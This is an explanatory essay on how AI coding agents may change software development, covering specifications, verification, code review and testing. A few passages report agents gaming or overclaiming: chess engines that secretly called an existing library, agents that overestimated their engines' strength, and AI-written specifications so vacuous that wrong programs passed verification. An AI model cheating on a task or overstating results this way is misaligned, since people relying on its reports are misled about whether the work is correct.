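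Regenerating all the code from the specification prevents this kind of drift, but the new code may behave differently. Böckeler's generated code varied from run to run, and according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), gaps in a specification can show up in different forms each time. Suppose a specification leaves ten choices open, and the model has a 95% chance of making each one the same way when it rewrites the program. The chance that it repeats all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about two regenerations in five would change the program's behaviour even though nobody had edited the specification. The team could prevent this by filling every gap, which makes the specification longer. It could also keep the old code and have the agent change only what is necessary, but then the team would be maintaining code again.

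Piskala's two examples of spec-as-source in everyday use avoid this problem, but neither uses ordinary English. One is Simulink, the diagram language that NASA used for Orion. The other is OpenAPI, a structured format for listing the requests a web service accepts and the data it returns. Because both have a defined meaning, they are very weak evidence that people can stop maintaining code when the specification is in prose.

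Burke objected that specification-driven development revives "waterfall", the practice of finishing the requirements before starting on the code. Evidence from the Upwork tasks suggests that this practice would miss many requirements. In the real conversations behind those tasks, Li and colleagues found that an average of 69% of the requirements clients revealed after their first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Almost a third came later, when the freelancer may already have been building.

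### Putting prose and code together

Burke's alternative is to keep the specification beside the code. His system, notlob, revives literate programming, Donald Knuth's 1984 proposal to write programs as essays with code embedded in them. In one of Burke's examples, a single file contains a paragraph explaining how to convert numbers to Roman numerals, a few lines of Haskell that do it, and tests that check results such as MCMXCIV for 1994, so an agent that opens the file gets all three. Notlob also maps which headings, functions and tests refer to one another, so that an agent can find related parts of a larger project.

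Burke built a working version for Haskell, Python and TypeScript, and used it for several programs, including a browser game with ten source files. He didn't run an experiment comparing it with ordinary programming. His account suggests that keeping prose and code together doesn't ensure that they stay consistent, since Claude sessions he set up to criticise his projects found mismatches between the two. In the game, the prose described mathematical properties that the program depended on, but the agent had written no tests for them.

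Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su (2025), in *Code Semantic Zooming*, did run an experiment. Their system, CodeZoom, adds a file of pseudocode, a readable sketch of a program, to each file of code. Conditions and loops follow a fixed grammar, and everything else is plain English. The customer program might look roughly like this:

```
for (each customer, oldest first) {
    if (email is blank) { keep the record; }
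    else { replace any older record with the same email; }
}
```

A user who wonders what "the same email" means can ask CodeZoom to expand that line and see how the program treats capital letters. The user can also edit the pseudocode. A coding agent then changes the real code to match and writes new pseudocode from it for the user to check. Because a language model translates in both directions, a mistake in the pseudocode could hide a mistake in the code.

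Ba and colleagues had 26 master's students do the same two tasks with CodeZoom and with Claude Code alone, in varying order. The tasks were to build a puzzle game and to add a feature to an existing project. On the feature task, 89% succeeded with CodeZoom and 59% without it.

The difference in understanding was larger. Sixteen of the students answered two multiple-choice questions about the code after using each tool. They got 18 of 32 answers right with CodeZoom and 3 of 32 with Claude Code alone. Each question had eight options, so random guessing would have gotten about four right. After using Claude Code alone, the students apparently knew almost nothing about the details they were asked about, including the algorithm their own game used.

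The sessions lasted only an hour, and two questions test understanding only weakly. CodeZoom also took more mental effort. About a third of the students complained about revising programs in it, and one called changing pseudocode by hand "cumbersome compared to Claude's fast iteration". Professional programmers with a deadline may well make the same complaint and go back to typing requests in English, even if they understand less of the code they get.

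## Could software stop being text that people read?

Some forecasters expect people to go further than Ba and colleagues' students and do without readable code altogether. They have proposed four main replacements:

| Replacement | What people keep | What runs | Who can inspect it | What would show that it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained models that do a program's job | Billions of learned numbers, plus examples | The model | Anyone can try inputs, but hardly anyone can read the numbers | Good results on examples it has not seen |
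| Machine code that AI writes directly | Machine instructions | The same instructions | A few specialists, or another AI system | Tests or a proof |
| Disposable programs | The result, and perhaps the request | Ordinary code, once | Anyone who looks before someone deletes it | A check of that one result |
| Unread code with a proof | Code, a specification and a proof | The compiled code | People read the specification, and a computer checks the proof | The proof, if the specification is right |

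### Trained models in place of programs

Karpathy made the case for trained models in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. A programmer who wants software to find cats in photographs can't write rules about pixels that work for every cat. But people can label thousands of photographs, and a training program can adjust the numbers in a neural network until its answers match the labels. Karpathy called those numbers a new kind of code, which people produce by choosing examples instead of writing instructions. He expected this kind of code to spread wherever the algorithm was hard to write and people could test results easily and repeatedly. He also admitted that people would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't.

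Matt Welsh, who then ran a start-up built on language models, went further in Communications of the ACM's *The End of Programming* (2023). He predicted that trained AI systems would replace most software, and that AI would write whatever simple programs people still needed. He gave no firm date, but said he would be amazed if universities still built computer science around programming in 30 years, or even 10. In Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, he later gave the example of summarising an article. Nobody can write down step-by-step instructions for doing this, but language models do it every day.

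Tax is close to the opposite case, because a legislature has already written the rules. Suppose a country charges nothing on the first $10,000 of income, 20% on the next $30,000 and 40% on the rest. The whole calculation takes four lines of Python:

```python
def tax(income):
    middle = max(0, min(income, 40000) - 10000)
    top = max(0, income - 40000)
    return 0.20 * middle + 0.40 * top
```

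Somebody who earns $50,000 owes $6,000 on the middle band and $4,000 on the top one, or $10,000 in all. A laptop can calculate thirty million of these bills in under a minute. Using a model instead, at one cent per answer, would cost $300,000. A tax authority could afford that, so errors are the bigger problem. If the model was right 99.99% of the time, 3,000 people would get the wrong bill, and they might have nothing in common. A mistake in the program could affect far more people, but it would affect everyone in the same position in the same way, so the authority could work out who they were and correct one line.

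The program is also much easier to test than a model. Anyone who reads it can see that the tax rises at a steady rate within each band, so a few checks around $10,000 and $40,000 are enough. A model's correct answer for $50,000 is only weak evidence about its answer for $50,001.

Engineers can often make a model give the same answer to the same input by fixing its version and settings. But a tax authority may have to recalculate a bill years later, and model versions don't last that long. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3 in 2020 and shut down the original versions in January 2024. With conventional code, a taxpayer who disputes a bill can also compare the program with the law, at least in a country like France, whose tax authority published the source code of its income tax calculation in 2016. A model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number.

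A sensible tax system would use both a model and a program. The model could read the receipts and classify a train ticket as a business or personal expense, since nobody can write complete rules for that. It could then run the program to calculate the bill.

Some working systems already generate software while people use it. In September 2025 Anthropic gave some subscribers a five-day preview of Imagine with Claude, a desktop whose windows Claude generated on demand. When someone pressed a button, Claude decided what it should do and wrote the code for the next screen. That November, Google's Gemini app began building custom interactive pages to answer some questions. Google's researchers found that people much preferred these pages to ordinary text answers, though pages by human experts were still better. The app also sometimes took a minute or more to generate a page.

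Both of those systems write ordinary web code that nobody is meant to read. NeuralOS, a 2025 research project, has no such code and instead predicts the next screen image from the user's mouse movements and key presses, so a folder appears to open although there are no files behind it. It handled mouse clicks fairly well but typing badly. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world that people can walk around in, and when Google opened it to some subscribers in January 2026, it limited each visit to 60 seconds. A generated world may still be fun if things change when the user looks away, but a bank needs account balances to stay the same between transactions.

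So far, Welsh has been right that AI would write programs but wrong that models would replace them. AI took over most of the coding at the leading AI companies within about three years of his essay, but it has added to the amount of code instead of replacing it. This could change by his longer deadline of 2053, since models will probably become cheaper and more reliable. But even a very cheap and reliable model would have little advantage over the four-line tax program.

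### Machine code and languages made for machines

In February 2026 Elon Musk predicted that, perhaps by the end of that year, people wouldn't bother with coding because AI would create the binary, the file of machine code that a processor runs. He also thought AI could produce a more efficient binary than any compiler could. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) quotes a blunter version without an exact date: "Code itself will go away in favor of just making the binary directly." With less than a month of 2026 left, coding agents still almost always write in ordinary programming languages.

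One reason is that machine code is long, and AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Claude's translation of Bun cost $165,000. If each line had needed seven machine instructions, the average for an early Fortran statement, and the cost had risen in proportion, the translation would have cost about $1.2 million. A compiler can produce those instructions for almost nothing.

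In *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, José Valim (2026), who created the programming language Elixir, gave other reasons for doubting that agents would replace compilers. He pointed out that a desktop application needs different machine code for each kind of processor, so its developers would want one shared version and a tool to translate it, which amounts to reinventing a programming language and a compiler. Languages also give different guarantees. For example, Rust guards against memory errors, while Erlang and Elixir isolate the parts of a program so that one failure is less likely to bring down the rest. Valim thought it unreasonable to expect a single low-level language to do all of this.

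Valim does expect languages to change. Designers have worked hard to save programmers typing, which matters much less when an agent does the typing. Many languages let a programmer leave out whether a function takes a number or text, and the compiler works it out. Valim would rather have agents write this down, because it gives the compiler more to check. Languages whose compilers can always work it out also tend to be more limited in what they can express and guarantee. He dismissed new languages "for coding agents" that mainly offer shorter notation, since they are designed around limitations he expects to fade.

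Valim's point about processors holds, although he makes his living from a programming language and so has an interest in languages surviving.

Acher and Jézéquel tested how much the choice of programming language matters to agents. Acher asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines (programs that choose chess moves) without giving them any chess knowledge or advice. The agents produced 34 engines, including 29 written from scratch in 17 languages. Chess suits this experiment because published tables give the exact number of possible move sequences from a position, so anyone can check whether an engine follows the rules correctly. Engines in different languages can also play each other.

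The agents produced at least one working engine in every language they tried. These included COBOL, LaTeX (a language for typesetting documents) and Brainfuck, a joke language with only eight commands. For LaTeX and several others, Acher and Jézéquel could find no earlier chess engine of similar scope. But unusual languages were much more expensive and gave weaker engines:

| | Mainstream languages | Specialised, old and joke languages |
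| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts for a working engine | A handful | About 25 to 50 |
| Estimated cost | About $2 to $30 | About $60 to $480 |
| Best playing strength | 1900 to 2100 Elo, in compiled languages only | Hundreds to thousands of points lower |

Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. The engine written in x86-64 assembly language, the closest the study came to Musk's binary, apparently did not reach the top band. The agent could use every instruction available to the C compiler, so the processor did not hold this engine back.

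The study covered only one kind of program, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. The agents were also more proficient in some languages than others and received different amounts of help, so Acher and Jézéquel don't claim that the languages themselves caused the differences.

Acher and Jézéquel's findings about checking may last longer. The agents tested their own engines without being told to, but overestimated their strength by 200 to 1,100 rating points. An engine 1,000 points weaker than its agent believes would score about one point in every 300 games against an opponent the agent considers the engine's equal. A few engines also called an existing chess library, which was cheating. Acher and Jézéquel studied the source code as well as the results, and such a call would be much harder to spot in machine code.

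One project does show that agents can usefully write at the lowest level. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes agents that write assembly language for RISC-V processors, with no higher-level source code, to build parts of the software that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 instructions because the processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the program adds the numbers in four pieces and carries between them, as people do when adding by hand.

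Few people would want to review those instructions. Instead, each program comes with a short statement of what it does and a proof that the statement is always true. Here the statement is that memory will hold a + b where it used to hold b, and the proof is about 20 lines long. The post's author dropped C because its standard leaves the meaning of some programs undefined, and most of the work in proving things about C is showing that those cases never arise. This is good evidence that AI can sometimes do without a compiler. But people still have to read the statement about a + b, and the instructions run on only one family of processors.

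### Programs for a single use

In 2025 Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a style of programming in which people "forget that the code even exists". That December he wrote that he had built entire apps just to find a single bug, because code was now free and he could discard it after one use. *Forecasting Developer Environments with GenAI* (Kula, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggested that disposable software generated on demand might replace software that evolves over years.

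Discarding a program after use saves mainly on maintenance, which INPUT put at about 60% of an application's lifetime cost. Suppose a charity wants to sort 2,000 survey replies into topics. An agent writes a script for $2, someone checks the result against fifty of the replies, and the charity deletes the script. If the charity repeats the survey every week, new scripts will cost $104 a year, but each may sort the replies slightly differently, so an apparent rise in complaints might come from a change in the script rather than a change in public opinion.

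Disposable programs are safest when they don't change the original data. The script that merges a shop's duplicate customers changes records that the shop will use for years. If it deletes Bo's record by mistake, somebody may need to know months later what it did. Researchers may also need to check how a result was calculated. Herndon, Ash and Pollin could find the five countries missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's average because they had the spreadsheet. A script takes up hardly any space, so it makes sense to keep it as a record even if nobody intends to maintain it.

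Valim raised the possibility that people will stop sharing libraries if an agent can build exactly what each person needs. That would be an improvement for something like the 11-line npm package that broke so many projects, but it would be much worse for encryption software. When thousands of projects use the same library, a flaw that one user discovers can be fixed for all of them, while a company with a private version has to find every flaw itself.

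### Code that comes with a proof

A mathematical proof could give people a reason to trust code they haven't read. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this has become urgent because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. The company and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. A library that opens pictures might open a billion such files without trouble and crash on the next one. Testing every possible file is impossible, because the number of files under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

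A proof can cover every possible input by reasoning about what the inputs have in common. Suppose a program copies a file into a space in memory, one byte at a time. If its write position starts inside the space, and each step either keeps that position inside or stops the program, the program can never write past the end, however long the file is. Anthropic turned existing fuzz tests into statements that a program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed check on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then proved these statements for 239 test programs across 123 libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

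Rocq, a program for checking proofs, verified every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning or read the 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian-language news site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

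The proofs are about compiled machine code, although people wrote the libraries in higher-level languages. Working on machine code avoids the need to trust the compiler, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, which describes a similar proof for the type of processor in most PCs. It also avoids the need to define a whole programming language precisely, which can be a huge job. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no exact written definition, so in practice it means whatever its standard interpreter does. Their agents have written more than 600,000 lines to define and prove things about 16% of that interpreter, and have produced 418 bug reports in the process.

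These libraries could still have bugs, because Anthropic's guarantee covers only particular test programs, which may not use every part of a library, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer that runs one thing at a time. OpenNET notes that the guarantee excludes problems with multithreading and faulty hardware. It also mostly concerns crashes, so a picture library that turned every photograph black could meet the same specification.

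In November 2026, Google DeepMind used agents to prove more demanding properties of machine code from the messaging service Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One was forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. The proofs covered a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

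That is 250 lines of proof for every line people have to trust, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully. It is about three times the length of the seL4 kernel, by the count in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). The processor definition can be reused for other programs, so the next project should need fewer new lines.

### When the specification is wrong

A bad specification can make a useless program look correct. Suppose the specification for the tax program requires only that nobody's tax is negative or greater than their income. A program that charges everyone nothing meets it, and a proof checker will accept a proof of that. Adding the bands and rates to the specification would rule this program out. But the specification would then be about as long as the four-line program and contain the same rules, so it wouldn't save people any reading.

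AI systems that write their own specifications do make this kind of mistake. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returned 0 and still passed verification.

They also used Claude to reproduce another team's method of generating verified programs. On one set of simple Python tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those did not state what the result should be. For these, the verifier confirmed properties such as whether the program would finish, while ordinary tests checked the answers. The method was designed this way, so the main fault is in reporting 99.1% as if it meant the programs were correct. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which links each program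 to a separate specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Errors can be harder to see than a missing statement. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, describe an AI system that had to translate a false algebraic claim into Lean, another proof checker. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number gives 3ˣ = 5. Since the condition could never be true, Lean would accept a proof that any conclusion followed from it, including 51.

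Software with a correct proof can also fail in parts the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports a case in which 105 million test runs found no memory errors in a program's own code but found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

Proofs save the most reading when the specification is much shorter than the program. A sorting program can be intricate, but its specification only has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, in the right order. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because no formula defines a comfortable seat. The school's program for spotting pupils who are falling behind is more like the seat. A proof could show that it warns teachers about every pupil whose marks drop by 15 points, but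 not that 15 is a sensible threshold.

### An imagined programming system from 2050

Kula and colleagues' paper came out of a meeting of 33 researchers at Shonan in Japan in October 2025. *The Future of Development Environments with AI Foundation Models* (Hu, Kula and Treude, 2025) describes how one group there pretended to be living in 3050 and digging up a programming system from 2050. The imagined system filled a room and responded to speech and gestures. A "super AI" acted as the processor, other AIs fixed bugs without anyone writing code, and a compiler detected ambiguities in ordinary language. People could simulate a change before making it, such as Google Maps sending everybody down the same road. Using software was no longer different from creating it, because every use could change how it behaved.

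The group deliberately ignored how anyone would get there, and the report describes its discussion as mostly science fiction, so the scenario is not an estimate of what is likely by 2050. It does raise a practical problem, because if a tax clerk's every action can change the tax software, two clerks may soon calculate different bills for the same income. The group imagined a system that records everything and can return to earlier states, so people could find out when the two versions diverged. But the tax authority would still have to decide which version was right, and for that it would need the rules written down somewhere.

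Another group at the same meeting expected source code to remain the main form of software, arguing that only source code could recreate the same program every time. This is a good argument against storing only prompts but a weak one against storing only machine code, which also behaves the same way on every run if the inputs and environment are the same.

### Why people may keep readable code

A better reason to keep source code is that it is easier to fix and update. If the top rate of tax rises from 40% to 42%, a programmer or an agent changes one number in the Python. In the machine code, a compiler may have copied that number to several places or combined it with others. In a trained model, there may be no single number for the rate. An agent could still edit the machine code, but it would have to read more, which would cost more and give it more chances to make a mistake. Even if people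 never read programs again, agents would benefit from keeping them in a compact form with names for things.

Efficiency and reuse are less decisive. When the rules are simple, an ordinary program needs far less computation than a model. But agents could probably produce faster code than compilers for the small parts of programs that specialists now write by hand in assembly language, as in the dav1d video decoder. A high-level program is also easier to move to new processors, although agents may make translation so easy that this matters less.

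The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive doesn't require companies to keep readable code, and a proof or a record of tests might be better evidence in some cases. But a company that had only a trained model, or had deleted the script, could struggle to explain what went wrong.

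AI may weaken these reasons by explaining unreadable software to anyone who asks. A lawyer could ask an agent how a program calculated a bill instead of hiring a programmer to find out. But the agent's explanation might be wrong, and it is much easier for another person or a different AI system to check if the code is readable. Companies may therefore keep code readable long after their staff stop reading most of it, just as debuggers still display compiled machine code as assembly language for the few programmers who need it.

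## Which of today's coding habits may look dated, and why?

In the 1960s programmers usually wrote programs in pencil on coding sheets, printed forms with a box for each of the 80 columns on a punched card. Keypunch machines were scarce, so specialist operators copied the sheets onto cards. Coding sheets disappeared when programmers got terminals and could type programs straight into the computer.

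Before handing in a program on punched cards, a careful programmer would desk check it, working through it on paper and writing down the value of each variable after every step. At a computing centre that ran each job once a day, a program with five mistakes, each hiding the next, needed six runs over six days to get right. On a machine that returns results in ten seconds, those six runs take a minute. Time-sharing and then personal computers made it quicker to run a program and see what went wrong than to check it by hand.

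Programmers also had to fit large programs into small memories. If a program needed 100 kilobytes and the machine had 64, the programmer might split it into a 20-kilobyte core and two 40-kilobyte parts, called overlays, that took turns in the same space. If the two parts called each other too often, the machine spent most of its time loading them. Virtual memory, in which the hardware and operating system move pieces of a program in and out automatically, took over this job, and cheap memory made such swapping rarer. O'Reilly's *The end of programming as we know it* describes an even older habit, entering a program one bit at a time by flipping switches on the front of the computer.

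The need behind a coding habit often remains after the habit disappears. Programmers still try to catch mistakes before they become expensive, but now they use automatic tests and code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code. Code review has already changed form once. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces it to Michael Fagan's 1976 inspections at IBM, which had six stages and could take up to 3% of a project's effort. Teams later replaced the inspection meetings with comments on a screen.

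A habit will probably look dated if people have it because they type slowly, forget things or can only read so much. It is more likely to last if they have it because they aren't sure what they want, because failure would do serious damage, or because several people have to agree. Many habits exist for both kinds of reason and may lose only one. Agents have limits too, including how much it costs to have them read text, so a habit that began as a help to human readers may survive because it helps agents.

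The test is little help in predicting when a habit will look dated. Python's official style guide still recommends lines of at most 79 characters, a width that dates back to early computer screens and, before them, punched cards.

### The case that most habits will go

Thorsten Ball, a programmer who has helped build the coding agent Amp, expects most of today's habits to disappear. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Ball (2026) called code review "already dead" and said the terminal was dead too. He thought unit tests might also disappear. He saw no proof that "good code" would matter, because its usual qualities make code easier for people to change, and people won't be changing most of it. He expected the remaining bugs to come mostly from people asking for the wrong thing, and thought that knowing what to build would matter more than ever. He expected these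 changes to take a generation, with some people still employed to write code in ten years.

Paul Dix, the founder and chief technology officer of InfluxData, which makes the database InfluxDB, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) predicted that writing code by hand and having other people review it was "headed for extinction", or would at least become a tiny share of software development. Dix was impressed by the Bun rewrite and also ran two experiments with Claude Fable 5.

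In the first experiment, Dix wanted other programs to read InfluxDB's data through Iceberg, a shared format for large tables. He worked out the requirements and a rough architecture, then had Claude direct other agents to write and review the code. After 14 hours they had a working version of several thousand lines. Dix then had Claude test it with two outside programs that read Iceberg tables, and Claude fixed a few bugs. In the second experiment, agents spent 28 hours on a system that copies data from small outlying databases to a central one. The result mostly worked. Claude then installed it on test servers, watched it run and fixed more bugs. The system was still running a few months later.

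This is good evidence that agents can build a substantial feature without a person reading every line. It is weaker evidence that a company can sell the result, because InfluxData had shipped neither feature and Dix did not consider them ready for customers. Both men build software products, but Ball has an interest in people trusting agents, while Dix's company pays to use them.

OpenAI has gone further with a product for its own staff. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, spent five months directing agents that wrote about a million lines of code. The engineers wrote none of it, and the team did not require anyone to review it. Lopopolo estimated that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. That estimate is not based on a comparison, and OpenAI sells the agent the team used, but hundreds of people at the company had used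 the product.

### Typing, editors and terminals

Typing code fits the test best, because it exists only to get a program out of someone's head and into the computer. In August 2026 the programmer Jorge Manrubia wrote in *Oh my craft!* that he had not produced a line of code himself for months, although he used to consider crafting every detail essential. He added that he rarely opened his code editor any more, and then only to read. He is one enthusiast, but the figures from Anthropic and Google are consistent with his account.

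A code editor helps people type code by completing names and closing brackets, and helps them read it by showing what changed or where a function is defined. The typing features are losing their purpose, but the reading features will matter for as long as people read code.

The terminal is a window in which people control a computer by typing commands. For example, `grep -rn "tax" src` finds every line that mentions tax in a folder called `src`. The `r` means "look in subfolders too" and the `n` means "show line numbers". People have to remember or look up hundreds of such details, unless an agent writes the commands for them. The agent still has to run those commands, and Lopopolo's agents used the same command-line tools as human programmers. Ball is probably right that people will stop learning commands, but agents can keep using them, just as computers still run machine code.

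### Reading every line

Monperrus, a computer scientist in Stockholm, argued that human code review has become redundant. He said reviewers can't keep up with agents and are bad at spotting subtle errors in code that looks plausible, so they approve whatever passes the tests. He proposed that a separate agent review each change, and that people step in only for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. He relied on earlier studies and ran no new experiment.

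Human review of code changes has already become less common at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer merged. By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many changes with 1.5 times as many reviewers, and AI reviewed 84% of the changes. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

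The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But it is a weak test of overall quality, because a team may repair a bad change instead of undoing it, or not notice it for a year.

Data from public projects are similarly reassuring about defects and security. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 changes by five agents with 4,027 by people. Within 90 days, teams had undone 11.5% of the human changes they merged, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. About 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a security warning sign, such as a password in the code, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, though its changes were several times larger. Kraishan's program searched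 for suspicious patterns but could not determine whether anyone could exploit them. The data end in July 2025, and people may have given agents the easier tasks.

Developers who review AI's code describe problems that such counts would miss. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 40% said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. Similarly, 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes, and 26% said less often. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem, but the team realised only after merging it that it would have damaged the way almost everyone viewed their mail.

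Among the developers, 71% said their reviews already focused more on design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Many used AI to help with reviews, and most thought it made them faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up.

Handing review to a second agent also works less well if both agents misunderstand the same thing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, and a reviewing agent catches 80% of the bugs it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, 10 remain. If half come from a shared misunderstanding, it misses those 25 and catches 20 of the other 25, so 30 remain. Monperrus suggested using several different models, which helps when the mistake is particular to one model, but much less when the request itself was misleading.

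Responsibility for code is harder to hand over to AI. According to Newman and colleagues, the Debian operating system project and the security organisation OWASP require human review, partly because they want a person to be responsible. The software company StrongDM, however, tells its agents that people must not review code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), nearly 60% of reviewers said that before looking at an AI-written change, they asked for assurances such as a human explanation or a clear human owner. Someone can take responsibility for a change without reading every line. So line-by-line review of routine changes may come to look dated, but approval by a named person seems likely to last where mistakes could do serious harm.

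### Unit tests

A unit test runs a small part of a program and checks the result. For example, a test might give a function the marks 60, 80 and "absent" and check that it returns an average of 70. Ball compared such tests to training wheels and asked why anyone who made no mistakes would need them. AI models had written him a 900-line C program for a small electronic device, and it compiled and ran perfectly the first time.

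But a test also records a decision. If an agent later rewrites the function to count absent pupils as zero, the average becomes about 47 and the test fails, even if the new code has no mistake in the ordinary sense. This reason for having tests remains however well agents code. Dix's argument depends on it, because he expects agents to produce complex software if somebody builds a way to verify that software.

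People may well stop writing tests by hand. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) evaluated tests by planting small faults in programs and counting how many the tests caught. Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people. Codex wrote 58 tests on average and people wrote 752, yet the people's tests caught only slightly more faults than Codex's.

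*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that agents added tests more often than people did, but modified and deleted them less often. It examined 114,134 changes that Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a change touched the tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. If 60% of people's changes touched tests, about 71% of comparable changes involving agents would. The tests covered about as much of the changed code in both groups.

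That could leave projects with a lot of outdated tests. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst with tests that still passed without checking what the program was now supposed to do. These tests are harder for an agent to notice because they produce no failure.

Tests also prove less when the same agent writes them and the code. If it wrongly assumes that absent pupils score zero, it may write a test that expects 47, and the code will pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues pointed out in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) that users then have to check whether the tests capture what they meant, as well as checking the code. For the school, reading a single line such as "60, 80, absent: 70" is still far easier than reading the program.

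### Style rules and architecture

Line width and blank lines help people read code, and Ball is right that they should hardly matter to an agent. He extends this to everything else people mean by good code, such as clear names, short functions and little repetition. Researchers have started to test this broader claim.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of projects, each consisting of a tidy and a messy version that behaved identically. They gave Claude Code 33 tasks and ran each one ten times per version. It was just as successful with messy code as with tidy code. With tidy code it processed 7–8% less text and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. A company that spends $10,000 a month on agents would save perhaps $700 to $800. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for keeping code tidy, so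 finding no effect on success went against their employer's commercial interest.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. The researchers removed the contents of some functions from real projects, had agents write them again, and kept the rewrites that passed the existing tests. They then asked each agent to make a further change, once starting from the human original and once from its own rewrite. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the agents did worse with their own code in 12 of the 16 combinations. In the largest drop, the success rate fell from 45% to 32%.

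The usual measures of good code, such as how complicated each function is, mostly failed to explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more. For example, two versions of the averaging function might pass the same tests, even though only the original rejects a mark of 105. A later feature that assumes marks never exceed 100 will work with the original but may fail with the rewrite. This is some evidence that code quality affects how well agents work, but not always in the ways that style guides emphasise. Newer models have overtaken all four that Patel and colleagues used, and may make fewer of these mistakes.

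Some conventions may change to suit agents. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) reports an observation that models process common English words more efficiently than programmers' abbreviations, such as `function` rather than Rust's `fn`, even though `fn` saves people six keystrokes. The paper also cites programmers who found that agents struggled with deeply nested folders. Both claims are based on practitioners' impressions rather than experiments.

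A program's architecture is how it is divided into parts and which parts may use which others. Teams choose it partly so that a person can understand one part without reading the rest. Lopopolo's team gave up on matching human taste in style but imposed stricter architecture than most small teams would. Each area of the product had fixed layers, and code could depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks rejected code that broke this rule, as well as files that were too long and names that broke the naming rules. Lopopolo wrote that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents needed it early.

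The reason was that agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents check regularly for violations. A structure first used to help human memory also helped agents, so the test gives no clear answer for architecture.

### Version control and shared libraries

Version control systems such as Git store a project's history as a series of commits. A team can go back to any commit, and several people can work on separate branches and combine the results. Agents need both abilities. Dix reports that the agents that translated Bun made 6,778 commits in 11 days, more than 600 a day. *GitLake* (2026) describes applying the same idea to business data, so that agents can try changes on a separate branch while people decide what to publish.

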